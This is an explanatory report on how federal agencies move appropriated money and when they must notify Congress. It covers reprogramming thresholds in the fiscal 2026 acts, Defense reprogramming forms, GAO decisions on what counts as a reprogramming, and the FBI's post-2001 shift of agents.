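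The House tried to punish the department with bills for fiscal 2020 that would have cut its limit on transfers from $6 billion to $1.5 billion. But congressional leaders and the White House agreed to keep the existing authority, with its $6 billion limit, as part of a larger spending deal. The committees did lower the amounts above which the department was supposed to seek approval. In February 2020, the department moved another $3.8 billion to the border, again without asking for approval.

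Statutory text worked better. In the CARES Act, the pandemic relief law of March 2020, Congress let the department transfer $10.5 billion among its accounts but excluded the counterdrug account previously used for the barriers. This effectively kept the relief money from going to the border.

In fiscal 2019 the department still sent the committees 13 other requests worth $5.9 billion, and they approved $4.5 billion. The requests they rejected at least in part included money for a cybersecurity personnel system and for the new Air Force One. Fisher's account still explains most of what the department did that year, but it fits less well when the President cares more about one project than about the committees' goodwill.

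### Control and flexibility

The executive branch has a good argument that circumstances change faster than Congress can pass laws. By the time agencies spend the money they budgeted, fuel may cost more, recruiting may have fallen short, or a war may have started. In fiscal 2005, the Defense Department moved money to buy armor kits for Army vehicles in Iraq and Afghanistan. The department has said that advance approval can take months.

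The executive can also argue that the committees are not Congress. If their reports had the force of law, a few members and their staff could give orders that neither house had voted on and the President had no chance to veto. Congress can still put any amount it considers essential into the act.

Congress's argument is that members approve a lump sum partly because the agency has explained how it will use the money, and that the explanation is worth much less if the agency can then do something very different. The objection comes from both parties. After the 2020 transfer, Representative Mac Thornberry, the senior Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, said that the department could not replace Congress's choices with its own priorities without Congress's approval.

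Putting all the detail in the statute would help less than it appears to, because Congress would have to foresee which details mattered, and an agency with a good reason to change one would need another act. Under *Lincoln v. Vigil*, people who lose a service usually cannot challenge the agency's choice in court, which makes the committees more important. Lawrence adds that Congress's own conditions on spending may be hard to enforce if judges are reluctant to review spending decisions.

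Agencies and the committees therefore both have reasons to prefer an informal system, in which agencies keep their flexibility and the committees hear about changes before they happen. The border transfers suggest that such a system protects ordinary programs fairly well but cannot be relied on in a serious political dispute. Congress has to write a limit into law if it wants the limit to hold in those cases.

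### When there is no table

The informal system also depends on the committees writing down what they expect, which they mostly did not do for fiscal 2025. Instead of the regular appropriations acts, Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution on March 14, 2025, which generally extended the previous year's funding and conditions through September. No explanatory statement or committee report accompanied it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section-by-Section Summary of the Full-Year Continuing Appropriations Act, 2025* (2025).

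Congress tried to get the missing detail from the agencies. The act required many of them to send the appropriations committees a spending plan within 45 days. The plans had to give figures for each program, project or activity, or in greater detail where the 2024 acts or their explanatory statements had called for it. OMB had to report every month how much agencies had obligated from each account, compared with the same period in 2024.

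The plan from the Department of Health and Human Services had asterisks in place of many amounts. Two senior Democratic appropriators counted 530. The department could not dismiss the requirement as a committee's request, because Congress had put it in the act. OMB's monthly reports could not fill the gaps because they covered whole accounts. They might show the committees that spending from an account was slower than the year before, but not which program was losing money.

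Even a complete plan would have shown only how the department intended to divide its money. The committees can usually compare each line with an amount they have just agreed on, but for 2025 they had the 2024 tables, which might no longer match what either side wanted.

Congress was more careful with the Defense Department. The act required a plan as detailed as the department's usual baseline for reprogramming, and made that plan the baseline for the year. The department first had to consult the defense appropriations subcommittees, and during those consultations the committees gave it their own funding tables. The House committee later used the amounts in those tables as the "enacted" figures for 2025 in its report on the next year's bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026).

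The act also bound the department to documents that were not laws. It barred new projects unless the House's 2025 defense bill or the Senate committee's version had provided for them. For classified programs, the department had to follow the amounts in a secret annex. Congress could evidently still control details in a year without an explanatory statement, but it did so mainly for defense. The act also raised the department's limit on general transfers from $6 billion to $8 billion.

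### The tables for fiscal 2026

For fiscal 2026, Congress went back to regular appropriations acts, which it passed in groups between November 2025 and early 2026. The defense act, which provided $839.2 billion, became law on February 3, 2026. Its explanatory statement, published in the Congressional Record of January 22, included tables with an amount for each line item.

The civilian committees and agencies could again compare agency plans with enacted amounts. The Labor Department's plan for BLS matched those amounts exactly, but this does not show that the amounts were binding, because an agency can choose to follow such amounts even when the law does not require it to.

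As of December 2026, the same rule applies to money for fiscal 2027, which began in October. A table binds an agency only if Congress makes it binding in the text of an act, and a full-year continuing resolution could again leave the committees without a new table. Even a nonbinding table can have a legal use as the baseline for deciding whether the agency must report a reprogramming.

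## When must an agency tell Congress that it is moving money?

An agency with a lump sum can usually spend it differently from what the committees' tables show, but it may have to tell the committees first. No single rule covers the whole government. Most agencies follow a provision in their own annual appropriations act. The State Department is also subject to a permanent law, and the Defense Department relies mainly on the explanatory statement and its own financial regulation.

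Rules for civilian agencies usually make notice to Congress a condition of using the money. Section 505 of the fiscal 2026 act for the Commerce Department, the Justice Department and the science agencies bars them from using their funds for eight kinds of reprogramming unless they notify the House and Senate appropriations committees 30 days in advance. An agency that skips the notice therefore breaks the law. The condition also covers fees that the agencies collect and money left over from earlier appropriations acts. The Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026) gives the full text.

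### Thresholds set in money

The table below compares four sets of rules. The Homeland Security act is in the Congressional Record (2026) for April 30, and the State Department's permanent rule is in the U.S. Code's *Reprograming of funds; notice requirements*. The Defense thresholds come from the Senate Appropriations Committee's explanatory statement, *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*.

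| Rule | Increase in a PPA | Cut in a PPA | Notice | Do moves add up over the year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce-Justice-Science, 2026 | Over $500,000 or 5%, whichever is less | 5% | 30 days | Not stated |
| Homeland Security, 2026 | Over $5 million or 10%, whichever is less | 10% or more | 30 days | Not stated |
| State Department, permanent | Over $1 million or 10%, whichever is less | 10% or more, if the move also exceeds the limit for increases | 15 days | Not stated |
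| Defense procurement and research, 2026 | Over $15 million or 20% of the budget line, whichever is less | Same as for increases | Committees' prior approval | Yes |
| Defense personnel and operations, 2026 | Over $15 million | Same as for increases | Committees' prior approval | Yes |

The Labor-Health act, which funds BLS and OSHA, had a similar rule in fiscal 2024. Its money threshold was $500,000 or 10 percent, whichever was less. Agencies had to consult the committees 15 days before a reprogramming and notify them in writing 10 days before.

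The words "whichever is less" make the rules much stricter for large programs. At the Commerce Department, 5 percent is the lower figure only for a PPA smaller than $10 million, so a $100 million PPA can gain no more than $500,000 without notice. If the rule said "whichever is greater", the limit would be $5 million. For a PPA of the same size, the limit is $1 million at the State Department, $5 million at Homeland Security and $15 million for a Defense Department research project.

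The civilian rules are looser for cuts. The Commerce Department could take $4 million from a $100 million PPA without reaching the 5 percent threshold. But it would still have to notify the committees unless it divided the money so that no PPA received more than $500,000, the threshold for increases.

Only the Defense rule clearly adds separate moves together. Suppose a $100 million research line loses $9 million in January and $7 million in May. Each move is below $15 million, but they total $16 million, so the department should seek approval before making the second. The civilian rules refer to "a reprogramming of funds" and do not explain how to treat several small ones. An agency could argue that each move counts separately, though the committees might well see two moves into the same program as one increase.

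Some agencies may also move money between accounts. Homeland Security may transfer up to 5 percent of an appropriation to another, as long as the receiving appropriation does not grow by more than 10 percent. NASA may transfer up to 10 percent, as long as the receiving appropriation does not grow by more than 20 percent. Both must give the committees 30 days' notice.

### Deadlines and emergencies

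Notice periods would not help the committees much if agencies could move large sums in the last days of the fiscal year. Homeland Security may not reprogram or transfer money if it first notifies the committees after June 15, unless extraordinary circumstances threaten life or property. Its fiscal 2026 act became law on April 30, which left it about six weeks to send notices under the new rules.

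The State Department's cutoff is much later. It must send its notice before the last 15 days in which the money is available. The Secretary of State can waive advance notice if waiting would pose a substantial risk to human health or welfare, but must explain the emergency to the committees within three days after acting.

### Changes in programs, offices and staff

Many of the thresholds depend on the kind of change instead of the amount:

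| Change made through a reprogramming | Commerce-Justice-Science | Homeland Security | State Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a program | Notice | Barred unless Congress approved it when considering the act | Notice |
| Ending a program | Notice | Notice | Notice |
| Adding money to something Congress denied or restricted | Notice | Notice | Notice |
| Moving an office or employees | Notice | Not listed | Notice |
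| Reorganizing offices or programs | Notice | Not listed, but another section bars some reorganizations | Notice |
| Contracting out work done by federal employees | Notice | Notice | Notice |
| Cutting staff | Notice at 5% | Notice at 10% | Notice if funding for staff falls 10% or more and the move exceeds the money limit |
| Using savings from staff cuts | Notice if it would change a program | Notice if it would change a program's funding | Notice if it would change a program and the move exceeds the money limit |

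Most of these changes require notice no matter how little money is involved. The Commerce-Justice-Science act requires it even for a reprogramming that renames an office.

These rules can cover changes that the money thresholds would miss. When the hypothetical agency described earlier replaced 60 of its 500 employees with a contractor, the total for each activity could have stayed the same. But the agency cut its staff by 12 percent and contracted out work that federal employees had been doing. Either change would require notice under the Commerce-Justice-Science or Homeland Security act, if the switch counted as a reprogramming.

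Small differences in wording can affect when an agency must give notice. If the Justice Department saves money by leaving jobs vacant, it must give notice before using the savings in a way that changes a program "as approved by Congress", which could include changing the program's work. Homeland Security's rule covers only changes in "funding levels".

The Homeland Security rule is also broader than the others in how it defines a new program. Its ban on creating programs without Congress's approval includes "any new function or requirement" within an existing PPA, so the department cannot assume that it may use a reprogramming to start a new kind of work just because the work fits under an existing budget line.

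Other parts of the Homeland Security act require the department to report changes in its work even when it moves no money between PPAs. Before starting a pilot program that uses more than 10 full-time equivalents or at least $5 million, the department must report the pilot's objectives, assessment method, schedule and estimated cost. This does not apply to the testing or initial deployment of information technology under a procurement contract. The department might therefore not have to report a trial that replaces a clerical process with purchased software, though it would have to report one of the same size that relied on new staff.

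Homeland Security must also tell the committees at least 10 business days before its Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) pauses certain grants or training courses. A waiver is available in extraordinary circumstances that threaten life or property. The rule is unusually direct because it applies even if FEMA stops teaching a course without moving the money elsewhere.

Congress sometimes bans a change outright. In fiscal 2026 it kept a provision, first enacted for fiscal 2008, that stops the Coast Guard from using its funds to reduce the mission or staffing of its Operations Systems Center. It also kept a ban on contracting out the work of the National Vessel Documentation Center. The administration had proposed deleting both, according to Painter's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026).

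### Baselines for money, staff and organization

A 10 percent cut means little unless the agency and the committees agree on the starting figure. For funding, they can usually take that figure from the committees' table or the operating plan. NASA must submit a spending plan at the level of individual projects and activities, and the act treats the plan itself as a reprogramming. NASA must treat later changes the same way if they cross the thresholds in section 505.

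Staff numbers are harder to establish because they change every week. The Homeland Security act requires a monthly report on the department's budget and staffing, and makes the initial staffing report the baseline for later cuts. Painter notes that earlier acts had not stated this baseline explicitly.

The date of the baseline is still in some doubt. Painter describes it as the initial report for the fiscal year, which began in October 2025. The act, which did not become law until April 2026, refers to the initial report submitted under its own provision. If that report is the baseline, it would already reflect staff cuts made in the first seven months of the fiscal year, and the department could cut staff by almost 10 percent more before it had to give notice.

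The baseline is different when Homeland Security contracts out work. The department must notify the committees before contracting out work that federal employees already do or new work that the President's budget proposed to give to federal employees, so the budget request can determine whether notice is required.

Agencies covered by the Financial Services act, including the Treasury Department, must send the committees baseline reports within 60 days of enactment. The Senate Appropriations Committee's explanatory statement, *Financial Services and General Government Appropriations Act, 2026*, reminds them to include complete organization charts. Without a chart, the committees might struggle to tell whether an agency had reorganized an office.

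### How the Defense Department seeks approval

The Defense Department has the most detailed system. It sets the baseline on form DD 1414, requests changes on the DD 1415, and uses the DD 1416 to report what has happened to the money, including smaller changes that needed no request.

The department generally may not reprogram or transfer any of the year's money until it has submitted the DD 1414, which is due 60 days after enactment. The exception is for emergencies. For fiscal 2026, the department sent the form on March 4, about a month after the act became law. The Department of Defense's *DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026) starts with the amounts in the printed budget justification, adds or subtracts the changes Congress made, and gives a final base for each item. In the Army's main operation and maintenance account, for example, the department had presented $59.0 billion to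 Congress. Congress's changes brought the base down to $57.3 billion:

| Budget activity | Base for fiscal 2026 (millions) |
|---|---|
| Operating forces | $38,570.7 |
| Mobilization | $468.9 |
| Training and recruiting | $5,365.9 |
| Administration and service-wide activities | $12,911.8 |
| Total | $57,317.3 |

The $15 million threshold applies to moves between these four activities. It equals about 3 percent of the mobilization money but only 0.04 percent of the money for operating forces. Because the operating forces line is so broad, the committees also require the Army to get prior approval before moving more than $15 million out of certain smaller groups within it, such as Land Forces Readiness.

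Some much smaller items get stronger protection. If Congress adds money for a specific item in the funding tables, the department must get prior approval to cut that item by any amount. The Army's 2026 list includes $10 million for "AI integration" and $19 million for female body armor. The Army National Guard's personnel account has a protected item of $600,000 for marksmanship training.

After setting the baseline, the department sorts its moves of money into categories. McGarry counted the published actions in most of them for fiscal 1999 through fiscal 2019:

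| Category | What it covers | Role of the committees | Published actions, fiscal 1999–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Moves above the thresholds, new or ended programs, larger purchases of major weapons, and most uses of general transfer authority | Approve, reject or change the request | 581 |
| Internal | Moves that keep to the purpose Congress intended, such as correcting the line that holds the money | No new approval | 1,168 |
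| Below threshold | Changes of purpose too small to need approval | Receive totals later | Not included |
| Letter | Transfers that a law specifically authorizes | Congress has already acted | 357 |
| Military construction and family housing | Changes to building projects, under separate rules | Approve some of them | 125 |

The two remaining actions in McGarry's count were the 2019 border-barrier transfers, which the department did not place in any of the usual categories.

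For a prior-approval request, the department's comptroller gets OMB's agreement and sends a DD 1415 to the Armed Services and Appropriations committees in each chamber. The chair and senior minority member of each committee, eight members in all, then review the request. The department usually sends requests about once a month. It also combines many of them into one large request each year, due before June 30.

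The thresholds have changed several times. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) lists the adjustments through fiscal 2024:

| Fiscal year | Military personnel | Operation and maintenance | Procurement | Research and development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $10 million | $15 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| 2005 | $10 million | $15 million | $20 million or 20% | $10 million or 20% |
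| 2018 | $10 million | $20 million | $20 million or 20% | $10 million or 20% |
| 2019 | $10 million | $15 million | $20 million or 20% | $10 million or 20% |
| 2020 | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million or 20% | $10 million or 20% |
| 2024 and 2026 | $15 million | $15 million | $15 million or 20% | $15 million or 20% |

Where the table gives a percentage, the lower figure applies. In March 2024 a commission on defense budgeting recommended raising the thresholds so that the department could respond to threats faster. The highest, for procurement, would have been $40 million. Congress has kept the thresholds at $15 million. The commission also wanted the department eventually to be able to reprogram 0.1 to 1.5 percent of an account, depending on the type of appropriation. Even the lowest percentage would come to $57 million in the Army's main operation and maintenance account.

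The committees learn about below-threshold moves from the DD 1416. For fiscal 2026, the department must file it quarterly for procurement and research, but only once a year for military personnel and operation and maintenance. The accounts reported once a year receive the larger share of the budget and pay for most of the department's daily work. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2026 act provided about $488 billion for them, compared with $313 billion for procurement and research. The military services and defense agencies approve below-threshold moves themselves and report them in total, so a reader may see that a line has gained $8 million but not how many separate decisions produced the increase.

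The number of actions published by the department peaked at 198 in fiscal 2005, during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and fell to 68 in fiscal 2018. The value of prior-approval and internal actions peaked at $48.9 billion in fiscal 2008 and had fallen to $10.4 billion by fiscal 2017. These amounts overstate how much the department changed its plans, because internal actions often move money to a different line without changing its purpose.

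In fiscal 2016 and 2017 the department used, on average, less than half of its limit on general and special transfers. In fiscal 2019 it used $5.1 billion of the $6 billion available, mainly because of transfers for the border barriers. Without those transfers, it would have used about 43 percent of the limit.

### What notices contain and who can read them

The laws are much more precise about when an agency must send a notice than about what to put in it. Section 505 of the Commerce-Justice-Science act requires 30 days' notice but does not require the agency to list the affected programs, give a reason or describe the effect on its work. The general reprogramming rule for Homeland Security does not require these details either, so committees that want them have to ask.

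A few specific rules do say what the committees must receive:

| Notice | Required contents |
|---|---|
| Defense prior-approval request (DD 1415) | Proposed funding changes by line item or project |
| FEMA's pause of a grant or training course | Reason for the pause, plans to make up missed classes, and budgetary impact |
| Homeland Security grant or contract award | Amount, fiscal year of the money, contract type and account |
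| State Department emergency waiver | Explanation of the emergency |

A reader would learn the most about a change in activity from the FEMA notice, because it must cover the classes as well as the money. Homeland Security must also notify the committees at least three business days before it awards a contract worth more than $2 million, a threshold that was $4 million under the previous rules. That notice might reveal very little, because it does not have to include what the contract is for. The committees might learn that an office was about to spend $3 million from a particular account without learning whether it was buying translation, software or security guards.

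The Defense Department's reprogramming records are the most accessible to the public. Its comptroller posts the DD 1414, the DD 1416 and the reprogramming actions the department has carried out, including prior-approval, internal and letter actions. A reader can compare the baseline with later changes for a particular weapon or research project.

The civilian rules in the table of money thresholds require agencies to notify committees but do not require them to publish the notices. The State Department must notify the committees that oversee foreign policy as well as the appropriations committees, so more members of Congress hear about its changes, but its rule does not give the public access either.

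Homeland Security has a stronger incentive to publish some of its records. Since fiscal 2024, its appropriations act has required it to post the reports it gives the appropriations committees. The fiscal 2026 act added that the department loses its authority to transfer or reprogram money if it does not comply. The monthly budget report, which gives obligations for each program, project or activity, could help outsiders spot a change even without seeing a notice. It is less clear whether a reprogramming notice counts as a report the department must post.

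## How much can an agency change without giving notice?

Most of the civilian notice rules apply only when an agency makes a change "through a reprogramming of funds". An agency that merges offices, abolishes jobs or gives its staff different work may not have to notify the appropriations committees if the change does not count as a reprogramming. GAO has ruled on several disputes over what counts, usually because senior members of those committees asked whether an agency should have notified them first.

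GAO first identifies the baseline, meaning the subdivisions Congress had in mind when it provided the lump sum, and then checks whether the agency moved money from one subdivision to another. If the agency moved none, it did not reprogram and the notice rule does not apply. Otherwise, it must give notice if the move had one of the effects listed in its appropriations act, such as creating a program or reorganizing an office.

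### Where GAO finds the baseline

Finding the lines is harder for a reprogramming than for a transfer. As GAO's *The Legal Framework*, a chapter of its manual on appropriations law, explains, an appropriations act defines each appropriation in specific language, so it is fairly easy to tell when money leaves one for another. To find the divisions within a lump sum, GAO has to look in other documents. It takes them in this order:

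1. The joint explanatory statement. GAO considers it the best evidence of what Congress expected, because it comes from both houses and reflects the amount they finally enacted. If the statement divides the appropriation, GAO looks no further.
2. Other congressional documents, mainly the House and Senate committee reports.
3. The executive branch's documents, including the agency's operating plan, its budget justification and the President's budget.

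The order can change if an appropriations act requires the agency to file its own baseline report. GAO then uses that report, as it did for the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) in 2022.

An agency cannot avoid the rules on transfers by calling a transfer a reprogramming. The United States Information Agency wanted to spend $4.6 million on an exhibition but did not have enough left in its salaries and expenses appropriation, so it used money meant for building radio stations and called this a reprogramming. GAO rejected that description in 1992 because Congress had not provided the radio money for exhibitions and the agency had no authority to transfer it.

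### Six offices at Social Security

In August 2017 the acting head of the Social Security Administration (SSA) announced a new Office of Analytics, Review and Oversight. It combined six offices that worked on fraud prevention, data analysis and oversight of disability decisions. That year's appropriations act required SSA to consult the committees 15 days before a reprogramming that "reorganizes or renames offices", and to notify them in writing 10 days before. Representative Tom Cole, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for SSA's budget, asked GAO whether the agency had broken the rule.

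SSA did not reprogram money when it merged six offices, according to GAO's *Social Security Administration—Application of Reprogramming Notification Requirement* (2020). The explanatory statement had a table that divided SSA's administrative money among the programs it runs, such as old-age and disability insurance and Supplemental Security Income, which pays benefits to poor people who are elderly or disabled. The table did not list offices. SSA charges its costs to each program according to the work it does for that program, and the six offices kept the same functions after the merger, so each program's share of the costs stayed the same.

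The same table could have shown a shift in work between programs. If SSA's staff had spent less time on disability insurance and more on Supplemental Security Income, the costs charged to the two programs would have changed even if nobody had moved to another office. A large enough shift could have required notice. SSA's accounts connect money to work more closely than many agencies' do, but only at the level of whole programs, so the table would not have changed if staff had switched from looking for one kind of disability fraud to another.

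The wording of the act supports GAO's reading, because the whole list of changes that require notice applies only to changes made through a reprogramming. A member of Congress could fairly object that, under this reading, part of the notice rule would rarely apply. Renaming an office is on the list, for example, but it costs almost nothing and seldom moves money between programs. Still, Congress could have required notice of any reorganization, whether or not money moved, as it has in some other acts.

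### The Commerce Department's inspector general

Two months later GAO reached the same conclusion for a much smaller organization. In April 2018 the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, which audits and investigates the department, had created a chief of staff position and reorganized its audit, evaluation and administrative work. The office asked GAO whether it should have notified the committees.

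In *Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General—Application of Reprogramming Notification Requirement* (2020), GAO had to go as far down the list of documents as the office's budget justification to find a baseline. The explanatory statement, the committee reports and the department's operating plan did not divide the office's lump sum. The budget justification divided it among three categories: executive direction and counsel, audit and evaluations, and investigations. The office had moved no money between them.

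The office could change a lot within those categories. One of them covers both auditors and evaluators, so the office could drop its evaluations and do more audits without moving money between categories. It could also stop auditing one part of the department and concentrate on another. But Congress had given the office some money for particular subjects, including the census and satellite purchases, and the office could spend that money only on those subjects.

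The justification also divided the money by object class, and GAO treated those divisions as part of the baseline. If the office had paid for its reorganization by moving money from travel to salaries, that would have been a reprogramming. An ordinary shift of money from travel to software might still need no notice, because it does not reorganize an office, end a program or do anything else on the act's list.

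In both 2020 decisions, GAO relied on the agency's own account of how it had charged its costs. An agency that kept poor records or described them inaccurately might get a favorable decision it did not deserve.

### Two judges at the futures regulator

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, cut jobs as well as rearranging them. According to GAO's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission--Reprogramming Notification* (2013), it eliminated the positions of two administrative law judges, who hear disputes within an agency, and their support staff. It formally laid off one of the judges. The chairman of the House subcommittee that handled the commission's budget asked whether it should have notified the committees.

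The CFTC had received a single lump sum for fiscal 2012, and its budget request included an item for an Office of Proceedings. GAO's manual uses the office as an example of what counts as reprogramming. The commission would have reprogrammed if it had moved money meant for that office's functions to different ones. GAO concluded that it had not, because the commission contracted for the service its own staff had provided, the office kept performing the same functions, and the savings did not go to a different purpose.

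If GAO followed its reasoning in the CFTC case, it might find that the hypothetical agency that replaced 60 of its employees with a contractor had not reprogrammed, as long as the contractor did the same work for the same activity and the savings stayed in that activity.

Under the Commerce decision, however, an agency whose baseline lists object classes would probably need to give notice. Replacing the 60 employees would move money from pay and benefits to contract services, and GAO would presumably count that as a reprogramming. When GAO summarized the CFTC case in 2022, it mentioned the office's functions and the use of the savings but not object classes. An agency in this position could argue that it doesn't need to give notice, but giving it would be safer.

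### A different baseline at OPM

In 2020, OPM, which manages the federal government's personnel policies, carried out a reorganization much like SSA's. It closed its Office of Strategy and Innovation and moved most of the office's staff to a human-resources services unit. It also moved a data team from the chief information officer's organization into that unit, then renamed the unit.

This time GAO found a reprogramming. OPM's appropriations act required it to send the committees a report to serve as the baseline, and OPM had submitted a financial operating plan that divided its lump sum by internal organization and then by object class. Moving the employees shifted $1,146,556 from one organization's line to another's. OPM told GAO that the employees were performing the same duties as before.

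GAO's *Office of Personnel Management—Application of Section 608* (2022) reached the opposite conclusion from the SSA decision because the agencies' baselines differed, although both agencies had mainly moved existing work into a new office. If OPM's plan had listed programs the way SSA's table did, the same move might have left every line unchanged.

The act barred OPM from using money for such a reprogramming without the committees' approval. GAO concluded that this requirement, a form of legislative veto, was not binding after *Chadha*, so the finding had less effect than it might have. If the act had required only notice, the money would not have been legally available until OPM gave notice.

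OPM had also broken a separate rule that applied whether or not money moved. Its act required agencies to consult the committees before "any significant reorganization, restructuring, relocation, or closing of offices". GAO used a dictionary definition of "significant" and decided that the changes qualified. OPM had closed an organization listed in its operating plan and created another, which would affect how much money each part of the agency needed in later years. OPM admitted that it had not consulted the committees beforehand.

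In its report on the bill, the House committee said the duty applied even when a reorganization involved no reprogramming. The committee expected agencies to talk to it before they decided, while it could still influence the result. A similar clause would probably have covered SSA's merger of six offices. It would be less useful when an agency changes its work but not its organization chart, because the clause covers "programs, or activities" only when the agency reorganizes, restructures, relocates or closes them.

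GAO's decisions also come too late to change most reorganizations. OPM's reorganization took effect on August 2, 2020, a House subcommittee chairman asked about it that October, and GAO answered in June 2022. By then, OPM's May 2021 budget justification had already shown the new unit with its own budget and left out the closed office. GAO ruled on SSA's reorganization more than three years after it happened.

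### Parts for a radar in Guam

The most recent decision, from August 26, 2026, involved a new use for equipment the government had already bought. From fiscal 2018 through fiscal 2022, explanatory statements set aside research money for a missile-defense radar in Hawaii. The Missile Defense Agency, part of the Defense Department, used the money to produce components, write software and study the environmental effects. Funding stopped in fiscal 2023. The department decided it no longer needed the components for Hawaii and would store them as surplus. In January 2024 it began moving them to a facility that would modify them for a radar in Guam.

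The defense committees had heard that the department was modifying the Hawaii panels, but the Senate Appropriations Committee argued that the department should have used the formal procedure for moving money. In the committee's view, Congress had paid for a radar in Hawaii, and using the parts elsewhere changed the purpose of the funds. Senators Mitch McConnell and Christopher Coons, who led the defense subcommittee, asked GAO for a legal opinion.

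GAO's *Department of Defense—Missile Defense Agency—Purpose Availability of Amounts Appropriated* (2026) found no transfer and no reprogramming. The agency had committed 98 to 100 percent of each year's research money for the Hawaii radar to that radar. It paid for the modifications from separate lines that Congress had provided for Guam beginning in fiscal 2022. Congress had also told the department to use existing programs to speed up the work in Guam. GAO found contracting records that supported the department's explanation.

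The decision makes sense legally, because the reprogramming rules apply to money and the department had already spent the Hawaii money as planned. It also shows a limit of the budget record. A reader who compared the tables with obligations over five years would conclude that the department had done almost exactly what Congress expected with the Hawaii radar, and would not learn that components were on their way to Guam. The department's fiscal 2023 justification gave an early hint when it mentioned exploring other uses for the parts and placing sensors in other locations.

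The five decisions compare as follows:

| Agency and decision | What changed | Lines in the baseline | Did money cross a line? | Did GAO find a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFTC, January 2013 (B-323792) | Cut two judges' positions and contracted for the service | The Office of Proceedings and its functions | No | No |
| SSA, October 2020 (B-329964) | Merged six offices | Programs | No | No |
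| Commerce inspector general, December 2020 (B-330108) | Reorganized audit, evaluation and administrative work | Three categories of work, and object classes | No | No |
| OPM, June 2022 (B-332704) | Closed an office and combined its staff with other units | Internal organizations, and object classes | Yes, about $1.1 million | Yes, of the separate duty to consult |
| Missile Defense Agency, August 2026 (B-336723) | Modified parts for Hawaii to use them in Guam | Each radar project | No | No |

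### How the baseline decides what Congress sees

In these cases, whether a change counted as a reprogramming depended less on its size than on how the baseline was divided. The OPM move was small, but it was between offices that had separate lines in the baseline. GAO also found a reprogramming when the Secret Service moved money between two PPAs that an explanatory statement had listed separately.

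Whether a change moves money across a budget line depends on how the lines are drawn. Suppose an agency has two offices, East and West, which both issue permits and carry out inspections. The table below shows whether four changes, each affecting ten employees who work on permits in the East office, would move money across a line.

| Change | Baseline of programs | Baseline of offices | Baseline of object classes |
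|---|---|---|---|
| The ten move to the West office and keep working on permits | No | Yes | No |
| They stay in the East office but switch to inspections | Yes, if the agency charges their pay to the program they work on | No | No |
| A contractor replaces them and does the same work | No | No | Yes |
| They keep issuing permits but check half as many applications closely | No | No | No |

The last change could matter more to the public than the other three, but none of the baselines would reveal it. The second could escape notice even with a baseline of programs. If the agency fixes each employee's share of the budget in October and does not update it when the employee takes on different work, the accounts will still show the original plan.

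The agency also has some influence over where the lines are drawn. It writes its own justification and operating plan, and the committees often build their tables from the categories in its request. An agency that describes its work in a few broad categories will cross fewer lines later. The committees can insist on narrower categories, but then the agency has to send more notices and the committees' staff have to read them. Some of those notices would concern changes like OPM's, where the same people kept doing the same jobs.

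### The FBI's agents after September 11

Even when an agency has a detailed plan for its staff, they can spend their time very differently. The difference can be measured for the FBI after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, because the bureau kept both a plan for its field agents and a daily record of how they spent their time.

The FBI told Congress about its first big reassignment of agents. In *A New FBI Focus*, his testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, FBI director Mueller (2002) proposed permanently taking 518 field agents off criminal investigations. Drug investigations would lose 400 agents, and white-collar crime and violent crime would lose 59 each. Counterterrorism would get 480 of them, and the rest would work on security and training. The administration had already sent the plan to Congress for review.

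Mueller also told the senators that these numbers were a minimum. He expected the head of each field office to "be prepared to devote whatever additional resources are necessary" to threats involving terrorism, espionage or computer attacks. He did not estimate how many more agents this would take.

A year later, Mueller told a House appropriations hearing that the FBI had not compromised its traditional duties. Government Executive's *FBI's antiterror focus doesn't threaten traditional duties, chief says* (2003) reported that more than 650 agents had been reassigned, 500 to counterterrorism and 167 to intelligence work.

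The time records showed a larger shift. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Internal Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization* (2004) compared the agents the FBI had allocated to each kind of work with the time agents recorded on it. The figures below cover non-supervisory field agents. The terrorism-related group also includes counterintelligence and computer intrusion cases.

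| Type of work, fiscal 2003 | Agents allocated | Agents used, from time records | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism-related | 2,811 | 3,656 | +845 |
| Everything else | 6,124 | 5,245 | −879 |
| Total | 8,935 | 8,901 | −34 |

The FBI's plan assigned 31 percent of agents to terrorism-related work, but that work took 41 percent of agents' recorded time. The 845 extra agents equaled 9.5 percent of the field force and exceeded the 569 positions that the FBI had formally added to this work since fiscal 2000. The total number of agents hardly differed from the plan, so a reader who saw only that number would have missed the change.

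The gap persisted in fiscal 2004, when the FBI allocated 5,753 agents to traditional crime but used only 4,474, a shortfall of 22 percent, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Reprioritization Efforts* (2005). FBI officials attributed the gap mainly to an instruction that field offices address every terrorism matter.

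Part of that shortfall already existed in fiscal 2000, when the FBI allocated 6,896 agents to traditional crime but used 6,664, which was 232 fewer than planned. Over the four years, the number of agents working on these crimes fell by 2,190, or about a third. The FBI formally reallocated 1,143 positions, which accounts for just over half of the decline. The rest of the decline, equal to 1,047 agents, happened without a matching change in the plan.

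| Shift | Share of effort | What the FBI told Congress beforehand | Record that revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal move of 518 agents, 2002 | About 6% of nonsupervisory field agents | The plan, with numbers | The plan and Mueller's testimony |
| Extra agents on terrorism-related work, fiscal 2003 | 9.5% of nonsupervisory field agents | That field offices would add agents as needed | Time records, in a September 2004 audit |
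| Shortfall in traditional crime work, fiscal 2004 | 22% of the agents allocated to it | The same general warning | Time records, in a September 2005 audit |

Congress therefore knew the direction of the change but not its size. The FBI's spending on pay would not have revealed the size either, because an agent who spends a month helping another squad costs about the same and is paid from the same object class. Under GAO's test, the extra shift in agents' work would count as a reprogramming only if the FBI's baseline divided salary money by type of investigation and the bureau charged agents' pay to the work they did.

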